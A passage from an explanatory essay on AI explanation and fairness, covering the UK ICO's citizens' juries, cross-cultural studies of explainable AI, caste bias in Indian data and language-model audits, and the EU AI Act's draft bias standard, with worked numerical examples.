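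Kidney matching is less clearly a medical case than most jurors assumed. One thought system C was the fairest because "it shortlists on organ suitability alone". But Americans spent ten years arguing over whether expected survival or waiting time should count for more, and predicting survival more accurately doesn't settle that. A patient could trust the prediction completely and still want to know which principle the hospital had applied. Another juror warned that the data would favour people who had been healthy enough to get a transplant in the past.

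The organisers invented the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. If the figures were real, the vote on strokes would be easy to defend. System A would misdiagnose 25 out of 100 patients and system C would misdiagnose 5. To match system C, doctors who used system A's explanations to look for mistakes would have to catch 20 of the 25 without overruling any correct diagnosis. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation artificial. Van der Veer and colleagues note that for some medical problems a simple model is about as accurate as a complex one, in which case patients lose nothing by having an explanation.

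A system's accuracy also helps patients only if doctors act on its results. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, warns that clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments have little confidence in opaque systems, which can lead to "decision paralysis". If doctors ignored some of system C's correct diagnoses, its advantage would shrink. Some jurors feared instead that doctors would rely on the machine too much and lose their skills. In an earlier survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they did not have to give up accuracy for it.

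The design may have led the jurors to favour accuracy in the hospital cases. They watched video interviews with a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported stroke survivors. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from people who might use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The ICO also conceded that its questions may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority, for whom the system is right. Someone misdiagnosed by system C would have more reason to ask how it happened.

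### How the regulator used the votes

Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a right to an explanation in all circumstances might go against citizens' wishes and interests, and that policymakers should set different rules for different fields. In March 2019, before writing its guidance, the ICO presented the juries' results to 57 people, 43 of them from the private sector, at three roundtables. Participants generally found the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Some said that organisations blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was cost. One said that people who knew their rights better might use them more, which some organisations might not want.

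The ICO kept explanations even where jurors had preferred accuracy, but decided to vary the type of explanation with the context. It reasoned that a patient who cannot follow a model's logic may still want to know that somebody has tested it. The ICO wrote its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and published it in May 2020. One chapter, *What are the contextual factors?*, lists five things to consider: the field, the decision's impact, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. After an urgent diagnosis, a hospital should concentrate on what the result means for the patient and how safe the system is. An organisation that relies on data about people's behaviour should say where the data came from and what it did to prevent bias. Even a shop that recommends products should give its basic reasons and say who is responsible.

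This was a reasonable use of the votes, though it went beyond them. The jurors had said when and why explanations mattered, but the organisers had not asked them what an explanation should contain or when people should receive it. The ICO's advice on which type of explanation to give in which situation therefore rests largely on its own judgement.

The 2020 guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code. Regulations that came into force in May 2026 require the ICO to write such a code for AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported in October that the ICO was still collecting evidence for it. The ICO has also published draft guidance on automated decisions. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft advises organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations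 of algorithms". The EU's Court of Justice said something similar in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.

### Surveys in other fields

Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but larger surveys support part of what the juries found. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK. In one, Americans rated how important an explanation was for 20 uses of AI, even if the system performed accurately. They rated it most important for reviewing parole and least important for organising photos. Representative samples from the two countries gave almost identical average ratings, 3.70 out of 5 in the United States and 3.68 in the UK.

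Respondents cared more about explanations when a decision had serious consequences or when the system was sharing out something scarce. How much they cared did not clearly depend on whether the AI made the decision or only advised a human, although some laws require explanations only for fully automated decisions.

Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider, which ran from a completely accurate system that nobody could explain to a completely explainable system that was "not at all accurate". On average, people favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more strongly when decisions were serious or goods were scarce. These same conditions had made people value explanations more when they didn't have to give up accuracy to get them.

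The preference for accuracy was weaker than it sounds. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the published figures imply that the average answer leaned towards accuracy by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many people leaned the other way. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, since few people would want a system that is never accurate to allocate vaccines, however well they understood it.

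Most jurors wanted an explanation for a decision to prosecute someone, even though the decision is a serious one. This seems to conflict with the slider results, but the five decisions in those studies concerned vaccines, rescue after a hurricane, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, not crime. The jurors' reasons suggest that the seriousness of a decision matters less than whether people can use the explanation and whether they trust the data. Neither study varied those two factors separately, so this is a guess.

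Explanations may also not be what people want most, and a vote between accuracy and explanation leaves no room for other demands. *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, from the British charity the RSA, describes the charity's citizens' juries on policing, healthcare and recruitment. The policing jury wanted human oversight of stop-and-search decisions and a system of accountability. In healthcare, the main worry was that AI would lack empathy. Only the discussion of recruitment centred on explanations, and there people also wanted an outside body to audit employers.

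People also need honest information about how explainable a system is. Nussberger and colleagues describe how Covid vaccines went to administrators before frontline health workers, and the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Someone who believed the officials might have accepted going without an explanation that would have been easy to provide.

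### Inner traits and circumstances

The juries and the slider studies took place in two rich English-speaking countries. Psychologists have long found that people elsewhere may explain behaviour differently, and *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) applies this work to AI. If a man robs a bank, one observer may explain it by something inside him, such as greed or a belief that he would get away with it. Another may explain it by his circumstances, such as having lost his job and being unable to feed his family. Likewise, a nurse may help a patient out of kindness or because nurses are supposed to.

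Peters and Carman cite four publications from 1984 to 1998 on cultural differences in how people explain behaviour. Participants from countries such as the United States mostly explained behaviour by people's attitudes, character or beliefs. Participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned social norms, the difficulty of the task or economic conditions. Psychologists commonly link this to whether a culture is individualist, where people tend to see the self as separate from others, or collectivist, where they tend to see it as connected to others. In parts of the Pacific, people are expected not to speculate aloud about what somebody else is thinking.

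Explanations of AI often sound like the inner kind. They list the factors inside the model that produced a result, and many describe the program as if it had a mind. One example comes from Wiski, a program that recommends exercises. Peters and Carman rewrote its message so that it refers to something outside the program:

| Kind of explanation | Why did the program recommend this exercise? |
|---|---|
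| Inner state | "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" |
| Circumstances | "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!" |

Peters and Carman suggest that many people in collectivist cultures might find the first message unsatisfying and trust it less. This is plausible, but the psychology supports it only indirectly. The older studies were about how people explain other people's behavior, and someone who explains a robbery by poverty may not want a computer's output explained in a similar way. Also, only the second message reveals that the recommendation is based on other users' results, and people in any country might prefer it for that reason.

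When a system makes decisions about people, their behaviour also needs explaining. The toy lender from the earlier sections might tell an applicant that the program considers her a poor risk, or that its rules require 60 points. Both statements explain what the program did. She may care more about how the lender explains her short time in her job, which could be a sign of unreliability or the result of a factory closing. The Wiski example doesn't involve explaining the behaviour of the person being judged, though that is where a preference for explanations based on circumstances would matter most to fairness.

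### A review of 206 studies

Researchers regularly test explanations on users, so they could have checked whether these differences carry over to AI. Peters and Carman searched three databases in July 2022 for studies that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. They found 206 from the previous ten years, nearly all from 2019 or later, and recorded whom each study tested and how broadly it generalised its findings.

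In 193 of the 206 studies (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond to an explanation. Ninety-nine studies did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) recruited only from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which have about 12% of the world's population. Nine recruited only from other countries, and 11 recruited from both.

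Most of the studies (88.8%) tested explanations of the inner kind, and only seven considered explanations that mentioned factors such as social rules or context. None compared people's responses to the two kinds. Of 34 earlier literature reviews on the subject, 28 did not mention that people's needs might differ between cultures.

The 81.3% applies only to the studies that named a country, and nobody knows who took part in the other 99. Peters and Carman left out papers in languages other than English, so they would have missed research that Chinese or Korean teams published in their own languages. They judged awareness by what researchers had written, and some of those researchers may have known about cultural differences without mentioning them.

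Peters and Carman used a strict test for overgeneralising. They counted a study as making a claim about people in general if it contained even one sentence such as "users prefer X", and 75 of the 107 studies did. These included 63 of the 87 studies with only Western participants and 5 of the 9 with only non-Western participants, but with so few non-Western studies, the difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

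The review shows that researchers had not run the relevant tests. Peters and Carman themselves say that the data are lacking to determine whether people in different societies need different explanations of AI. Engineers therefore have little evidence for either assuming that everyone wants the same explanation or designing a separate version for Asia.

### What a real test would need

*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* asked people which explanations they preferred in four scenarios, involving diabetes, a firefighter, pancakes and shopping. Some explanations referred to a goal and others to a belief. People with a holistic thinking style, who pay more attention to context and relationships, tended to prefer the goal explanations. Those with an analytic style, who focus more on separate objects and their properties, tended to prefer the belief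 explanations.

This fits the idea that people's habits of thought affect which explanations they like. But Peters and Carman count a program's statement that "my task is" to do something as an outside factor, because someone else set the task. That classification is not clearly right, since a person's goals are normally inner states. The result is also a correlation within a group of people, not a comparison of societies.

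*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that most of the available evidence concerns general attitudes to AI and trust in it, and that few studies directly examine what people in different cultures want. One exception is *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia made choices that revealed how much they valued 11 ethical principles in medical, financial and educational AI. Privacy, fairness and transparency were valued most overall, and preferences differed by country and by field. The study defined transparency broadly, covering everything from disclosing that a company uses AI to explaining a particular result, so a difference between Germany and China could come from any of these. It also did not compare inner explanations with circumstantial ones.

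A direct test would randomly give people in several societies one of two explanations with the same factual content, one in terms of the system's inner workings and the other in terms of its rules and setting. Researchers would need to compare the gap between the two versions' ratings in each society, as well as the ratings themselves. Suppose people in one country rate the inner-workings version 5 out of 7 and the other version 4, while people in another country rate them 6 and 5. The second group gives higher ratings, but both groups prefer the inner-workings version by one point. Only a different gap, such as ratings of 5 and 6 in the second country, would be evidence that the two societies want different kinds of explanation.

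Ratings would not be enough either, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. A better study would put a mistake in the applicant's file, such as listing two years in a job instead of six, and test which version of the explanation helped more people notice it. If people in one country liked the circumstantial version but it hid the mistake, its popularity would be a poor reason for a lender to use it there.

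### The danger of treating nations as cultures

Even a well-designed comparison can go wrong if it treats everyone in a country as alike. The two English juries differed in the recruitment scenario, although the organisers chose both to resemble the same population and gave them the same materials and witnesses. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B. If all the jurors had voted independently, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in fifty times.

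The Coventry and Manchester juries clearly disagreed on only one of the four scenarios, recruitment. The jurors had spent days talking to one another, so a few persuasive members could have moved a whole group. Nobody would attribute the gap to a cultural difference between the two cities, but if one of the juries had met in Chengdu, a researcher might easily have attributed the same gap to national culture. Testing several groups in each country would make this mistake less likely.

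Differences within a country can also be larger than those between countries. The study of cognitive style found that preferences varied with gender, religious belief, education and political party. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research in which being male, young or highly educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture mattered less. Carroll and colleagues grouped their participants by the choices they made. The largest of the four groups, with 47% of the participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers take this as support for regulation, because people who don't choose products on ethical grounds may be relying on someone else to set standards. But some of the group may have answered without much thought.

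Peters and Carman warn that the labels "individualist" and "collectivist" can make a varied population look uniform. In their own review, they had to use country as a stand-in for culture because most studies gave no other information. For new studies, they recommend asking participants separately about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and relevant values, then checking which best predicts their responses. A company that assigned explanations by country would give a Korean engineer in Seoul and a Korean farmer the same text, and might give the engineer's sister in Los Angeles a different one.

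In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, Okolo (2023) argues for working with people where they will use a system, through interviews, workshops and tests of early versions. This can reveal practical problems that a questionnaire would miss. In some communities, for instance, several people share one phone, so a private explanation of a refused loan may reach the whole family. Okolo adds that researchers must notice differences of power within a community, including those of age, caste, gender and religion. If a lender's researchers talk only to the most respected men in a village, they may feel sure they know what the village wants without learning what its women or lower-caste families would have asked.

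## Caste in India: fairness research outside the West

A fairness test can also overlook lower-caste families, because researchers have designed most such tests around race and sex.

Caste is a system of inherited, ranked groups whose members traditionally marry within their own group. The classical Hindu scheme has four ranks: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). In daily life people belong to one of thousands of smaller castes. Dalits, whom higher castes used to call "untouchables", fall outside and below the four ranks, as do the Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. Higher castes considered some work impure, such as clearing human waste, and left it to Dalits. Caste also exists among Indians who are not Hindu. India has made untouchability a crime, but in a 2012 survey only about 5% of marriages were between people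 of different castes.

Indian law sorts castes into broad categories. The Scheduled Castes are mostly Dalits, the Scheduled Tribes are Adivasi peoples, and the Other Backward Classes are a large middle group that is also disadvantaged. Everyone else belongs to the "general" category. Reservations are quotas in education and public jobs for the disadvantaged categories. The central government reserves 15% of places for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes. Since 2019 it has reserved another 10% for poorer people in the general category.

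Reserving places for a group is different from selecting every group at the same rate. Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of them Dalits, apply for 100 university places. Equal selection rates would give Dalits 5 places. A 15% quota gives them 15, so 30% of the Dalit applicants get in, compared with 9% of the others. An American auditor using the four-fifths rule would conclude that the university disadvantages everyone who isn't a Dalit. Supporters of reservations would answer that bad schools and poverty stopped many Dalits from applying, and that a measure based only on applicants leaves those people out.

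### Passing a test for sex and race

Suppose the toy lender opens in an Indian city, and 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Each group includes 20 Dalits, who are as likely as anyone else to repay.

| Loans approved | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit applicants | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Other applicants | 46 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 57.5% |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

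The lender passes a test for sex bias perfectly. A test using American racial categories would also find no bias, since it would put all 200 applicants in the same group. A larger racial test wouldn't detect caste bias either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for racial bias with 24,024 paired job postings each, but comparing races cannot show how a model treats two Indians of different castes.

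The lender can do this without asking about caste. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) lists surname, occupation, neighbourhood, language and skin tone among the facts that can reveal it. Surnames are often the clearest sign. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) gives Mishra as an example of a dominant-caste surname and Valmiki as a Scheduled Caste one. Occupation is informative because workers are still over-represented in their caste's traditional jobs, as *A Division of Laborers* (Cassan, Keniston and Kleineberg) found.

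Neighbourhood is a less reliable guide to social position in India than in many American cities, because slums and expensive houses often share a postcode. Removing postcodes from a model, a common precaution elsewhere, may therefore achieve less in India.

Software can also change the signs of a person's caste. Christopher, in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, describes how Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to improve the English in his fellowship application. He had not included his surname, but ChatGPT gave it as Sharma, apparently based on the "s" in his email address. Sharma suggests high caste, whereas Singha suggests a Dalit background.

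### Thirty-six interviews and three findings

Sambasivan and four colleagues at Google wanted to know whether the usual assumptions of fairness research hold in India. They interviewed 36 people with 10 to 30 years' experience working on social justice or with marginalised communities. The group consisted of 11 computer scientists, nine activists, six people working in law or public policy, five who studied science and technology, two development economists, two sociologists and a journalist. Twenty-four of them lived in India. Each interview was an hour-long video call in English.

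The researchers then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. They also analysed AI systems and policies in India from 2009, when the national biometric identity scheme Aadhaar began, using news reports, policy documents, community media and earlier research. They did not test any of the systems.

Sambasivan and colleagues' first finding was that Indian data often misrepresent people. About half the population had no internet access at the time, and most of those people were women, rural residents or Adivasis. Women often borrowed phones, so an app that assumed each phone number belonged to one person could mix up two people's records. In household surveys, men sometimes answered for women, and the survey recorded the answers as the women's own. Interviewees worried that the mostly middle-class users of safety apps marked Dalit and Muslim areas as unsafe, which could lead to more policing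 there.

Lending apps show how such data can affect a decision. Some treated daily calls to parents or more than 58 phone contacts as a sign of good credit. Interviewees said that the designers imagined a middle-class man as the customer. One interviewee had studied women who borrowed in male relatives' names because they expected the credit score to be biased against women. The women repaid the loans, but the lender's data would attribute the repayments to the men.

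The second finding was that developers are distant from the people their systems affect and hold themselves to lower standards in India than in the West. Interviewees said that companies used Indians to try out intrusive products and gave them little help when something went wrong. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically, but the driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. In the cities of Panchkula and Nagpur, Dalit sanitation workers had to wear trackers with cameras and microphones. Some women avoided using the toilet because they feared the camera would record them. Interviewees also described AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes, who might never have experienced the discrimination they were supposed to prevent.

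Sambasivan and colleagues found uncritical enthusiasm for AI among officials, journalists and the public. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting and mostly good for society. Delhi's police used a facial recognition system that reportedly could not tell boys from girls. They first used it to find criminals, then to find missing children, and later to arrest protesters. After unrest in the city in 2020, an official statement defended the software by saying "It does not see faith." A system that ignores religion and caste can still affect some groups more, for example if it searches police records in which they are over-represented. In 2015 Dalits and Adivasis were 34% of prisoners awaiting trial but about 25% of the population.

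### The charge of window dressing

From these findings, the researchers conclude that "localising model fairness alone can be window dressing in India". Suppose the toy lender adds caste to its tests and changes its formula until Dalits and others have equal approval rates. This would help the Dalits who apply, and the lender could advertise the equal rates. But it would not help a Dalit woman who has no phone, or one whom the lender refuses because of her brother's calls on a shared phone and who can't find anyone to correct the mistake.

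Sambasivan and colleagues still want researchers to adapt fairness measures to India, including its reservation quotas. They also want communities to help decide what a system is for, and journalists, courts and campaigners to be able to challenge it. They argue that fairness measures are not enough on their own. Evidence from Amsterdam supports this, since welfare recipients there had objections that no fairness measure could meet.

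The study is weaker as evidence of what marginalised Indians want. Most interviewees spoke as experts or activists on behalf of communities, and whether they were entitled to do so is a separate question. The researchers found some of them through personal contacts and interviewed all of them in English, which they say only about 10% of Indians understand. All five researchers acknowledge coming from privileged class or caste backgrounds. A sanitation worker might care more about wages than about the tracker, or object to it for reasons no activist mentioned.

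Interviews like these also can't show how common a problem is. One confirmed case proves that employers have used trackers on Dalit workers, but we can't tell how many developers are careless from "many respondents" agreeing that they are. Some of the facts are also out of date. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 73 million daily ChatGPT users in India in December 2025, which made India the chatbot's largest market. That is still only about 5% of the population, so the warning about who is missing from the data still applies.

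Sambasivan and colleagues make the West look better than it is when they contrast India with a West where companies are fairly responsive to complaints and journalists are active critics. COMPAS defendants and the Austrian phone customer also had weak recourse, and Amsterdam's training data were unrepresentative. Bad data and weak recourse are general problems, even if they are worse in India, and remedies such as a right to an explanation could help in any country. Caste categories, the facts that reveal caste, and reservations are much more specific to India, so a team that has only worked on race in America would have to learn about them from people who know them.

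### Measuring caste bias in language models

Since 2021 researchers have measured caste bias directly, mostly in language models. The clearest results are about which groups appear in the models' output. Zaveri and Shah asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 50 names of people in each of 128 occupational groups. Scheduled Caste surnames made up at most 4% of the names in any broad division of jobs, and Scheduled Tribe surnames at most 1%, although these groups make up 17.9% and 15.8% of India's workers. When the researchers asked for names from every category, the models included more people from these groups but placed them disproportionately in jobs that need little education.

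Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When they asked only for a story that mentioned caste, the general castes were heavily overrepresented, exceeding their share of the population by up to 57 percentage points. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced the excess in some states and overcorrected in others. Inter-caste marriages were also more common in the stories than in real life. The researchers suggest that this was due more to chance than to tolerance, because the model chose the bride's and groom's castes independently.

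Other tests measure stereotyping. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions that the given text does not contain enough information to answer, and hints at a person's group without naming it. A score of zero means a model's answers do not lean towards the stereotype. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.60 on caste, their highest average for any characteristic. The closed models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.23 and 0.15. Caste scores were close to zero when the text did contain the answer, so these models relied on stereotypes mainly when they lacked the information to answer.

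It can be hard to tell whether a model is prejudiced or is accurately describing other people's prejudice. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 real profiles from an Indian marriage website and varied only the caste and income. Five models rated each profile from the viewpoint of a possible spouse. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, and Dalits were penalized further. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings, so local development alone does not solve the problem.

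However, the prompt described the possible spouse as coming from "a traditional family" and asked about social acceptance. An honest matchmaker might also say that such a family would object to a Dalit. Naik and colleagues accept that the ratings depend on the viewpoint they specified. A marriage website that used these ratings to decide which profiles to show would reinforce the prejudice, even if every rating were accurate.

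Bias in advice about pay could cost people money. Nair and colleagues wrote 39,150 prompts in which Indian technology workers ask about salaries, raises, job offers or prices, changing one fact about a person's identity at a time. They measured the gap between two suggested amounts as the difference divided by the average, so the gap between 1 million and 1.2 million rupees is 18%. For prompts in English that differed only in caste, the average gap ranged from 8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model.

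This average doesn't reflect which castes get the higher figure, so it cannot show that models tell Dalits to ask for less. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently the same castes came out ahead, from 0 (no consistent order) to 1 (always the same order). Sarvam scored only 0.09 for caste, which was not statistically significant, and its ranking of castes changed when the researchers reworded the question. Its large gap looks more like erratic advice than a steady preference for high castes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much smaller gap, 10%, but a more consistent order, at 0.27. Someone trying to prevent caste discrimination might worry more about Claude's results.

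The evidence on hiring is mixed. Zaveri and Shah gave ChatGPT 12 résumés at a time, four with surnames from Scheduled Castes, four from Scheduled Tribes and four from everyone else, and asked it to choose three. They repeated this 1,000 times and report that the models shortlisted people from marginalised castes 16% of the time. If that figure is for both marginalised groups together, as the wording suggests, a model that ignored surnames would have reached 67%. Even if it is for each group separately, the expected figure would be 33%.

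Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no such effect in four newer open-weight models. Across 80 versions of each résumé with different names, there was no statistically significant link between Scheduled Caste or Tribe surnames and the scores. One model did give "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé, but other pairs differed in the opposite direction, as they would if the scores were simply unstable.

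Both results may be right. Newer models may be less biased, or the second test may have been easier to pass. Roy and colleagues had the models score résumés one at a time, whereas choosing three people out of 12 can turn a slight preference into a rejection. They also sorted surnames roughly, counting Nadar as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname though Nadars are usually classed as a backward class. Mistakes like that make a real effect harder to detect.

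One of the four models, GPT-OSS-120B, was also included in the stereotype test, where it scored 0.41 when the text named a person's caste. So a model can give stereotyped answers to vague questions without marking down Dalit résumés on average. An employer should test a model on the actual task before concluding that it is safe or unsafe.

### India's guidelines and the dispute over categories

The Indian government set up a committee in July 2025 to draft a framework for AI. According to the Press Information Bureau, its instructions included drawing on existing laws and reviewing developments abroad. The resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) appeared that November and set out seven principles for any sector and any technology, including "Fairness & Equity" and "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines commit the government to fairness, but so broadly that a bank would have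 to decide for itself which castes to compare and whether a loan model may favour Dalits as a reservation would.

Indians also disagree about who belongs in the disadvantaged categories. Under an amended 1950 presidential order, only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to a Scheduled Caste, so Dalits who convert to Christianity or Islam lose that status. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups, so that the better-off do not take most of the reserved places. Hindustan Times' *Caste bias has made empathy impossible* (2026), an opinion column, links the rise of some marginalised castes to growing upper-caste resentment of reservations.

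Even the sizes of the groups are uncertain. Sambasivan and colleagues put Dalits at 17% of the population, while Seth and colleagues put the Scheduled Castes at 25%. Every census since independence has counted the Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not the other castes, so figures for the backward classes are estimates. The next census is supposed to record everyone's caste, but the government has chosen an open-ended question instead of a list.

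In Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, a member of an official panel on backward classes warns that an open-ended caste census could produce unusable data, because officials have no legal authority to merge different spellings afterwards. A separate caste survey in 2011 had that problem and recorded millions of different caste names. In an interview with Ashraf (2026), *Government Did A U-Turn On Caste Census*, the retired judge V. Eswaraiah accuses the government of trying to sabotage the count and "bury" the backward classes of several religions.

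These disputes affect the audits. Zaveri and Shah, like Roy and colleagues, used data from the 2011 survey to sort surnames and compared the Scheduled Castes and Tribes with everyone else. This put the backward classes, perhaps 35% to 40% of Indians, in the same group as Brahmins. A model could treat the backward classes badly and still pass both tests.

### Recognising caste in other countries' laws

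Indians abroad have raised the same problem in countries whose laws do not mention caste. In 2020 California's civil rights agency sued the technology company Cisco, alleging that two higher-caste managers had discriminated against a Dalit engineer. The agency dropped its claims against the managers in 2023 but continued its case against the company. That year Seattle became the first American city to add caste to its anti-discrimination law. California's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it because he thought existing bans, such as the one on ancestry discrimination, already covered caste. Some Hindu organisations had opposed the bill because they thought it would single out South Asians for suspicion.

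Britain has had a similar argument. In 2013 Parliament required the government to add caste to equality law. A tribunal ruled the next year that caste could sometimes count as part of a person's "ethnic origins", and in 2018 the government decided to leave the matter to the courts.

Relying on existing categories can work in a lawsuit, where a lawyer can argue that caste is a form of ancestry. It works less well for testing software, because an engineer working through a list of protected characteristics will test for race and never think of caste. One of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that white colleagues in Silicon Valley don't know enough about caste to notice the harm. But if the law named caste, an American employer testing for bias would have to ask applicants their caste or guess it from their surnames, and a manager who wanted to discriminate could use the same information.

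## The EU's technical standard on bias: a law leaves the definition to others

European Union law does not name caste either. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "social origin" and "birth", and these could cover caste. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, requires companies to look for bias in certain systems but does not specify how to measure it. Two private standards organisations are writing a European standard to fill in the Act's details, including that method. Their draft requires companies to start from the Charter's list when they work out which groups an AI system might harm, but it leaves the choice of fairness measure to the company that builds the system.

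### A duty to look for bias, but no duty to be fair

The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit, education and welfare. The company that develops such a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as an employer, is a deployer. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, describes the provider's main duties on bias. The provider must examine its data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

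None of these duties mentions fairness. In a 2026 paper, the legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer compared what the word does in four EU laws that affect AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) gives their findings:

| Law | Subject | What "fairness" does in it |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | Governs how organisations process data, rather than how an AI system treats people; its content is still contested |
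| Digital Markets Act | The market power of the largest platforms | Mostly names the goal of "fair markets" and has little meaning as a rule |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | Never applies to an algorithm in the binding text, which relies on transparency, diligence and balancing rights |
| AI Act | AI systems | Appears in the non-binding preamble, with no duty attached |

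The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle for the AI Act, but the final text left it out. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical content that fairness acquires under the Act to come from technical standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination. A law can protect people without using the word "fairness", as the EU's directives on indirect discrimination do. But under those directives, a court judges a practice after someone complains, whereas an AI provider has to test its system before selling it and needs to know what to calculate.

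### How a private standard gets legal force

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks them or a third organisation for telecommunications to write a standard, the result is called a harmonised standard. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

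The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. A law on toys or lifts states the essential safety requirements, and the standards contain the measurements and tests. Under the presumption of conformity, a manufacturer that follows a standard does not have to prove separately that its method satisfies the law, because the Commission has already compared the standard with the legal text. A manufacturer may use another method, but it must then prove that the method satisfies the law.

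An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system breaks the Act, and following the standard is no defence under other laws. A woman rejected by a compliant hiring tool could still sue the employer for indirect discrimination.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft (hence "prEN"). CEN and CENELEC opened it for public comment the same month.

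### Two hiring tools that could both comply

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, reports that the draft requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, then choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice. Before testing, the provider must also set its tolerances, meaning the largest error or gap it will accept. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft states that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once.

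Suppose two companies sell tools that shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs. Both identify women as a group at risk, because more women have had career breaks. They test their tools on the same past records of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, which list 5,000 of the men and 3,000 of the women as qualified. The first company thinks the supervisors who made those records underrated women, so it chooses equal selection rates and leaves career breaks out of its formula. The second company trusts the records and wants qualified men and women to have the same chance of being shortlisted, so it chooses equal true positive rates.

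| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
| Largest gap allowed | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Men shortlisted | 4,000 (40%) | 4,500 (45%) |
| Women shortlisted | 3,800 (38%) | 3,040 (30.4%) |
| Qualified men shortlisted | 3,600 of 5,000 (72%) | 4,000 of 5,000 (80%) |
| Qualified women shortlisted | 2,700 of 3,000 (90%) | 2,340 of 3,000 (78%) |
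| Gap by its own measure | 2 points | 2 points |
| Gap by the other company's measure | 18 points | 14.6 points |

Each tool passes its own company's test and clearly fails the other's. On Napolitano's account, both companies could comply if they justified their choice of test. That choice matters to applicants because the first tool shortlists 760 more women than the second.

The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider to show that its system is acceptable. Suppose the second company had tested its tool on only 100 men and 100 women, including 50 qualified men and 30 qualified women, and again found a gap of 2 points. With so few people, the true gap could easily be more than 15 points. If the tool were presumed fair, it would pass for lack of evidence against it, but under the draft's approach the company would need more data. Amsterdam's welfare pilot was inconclusive in the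 same way.

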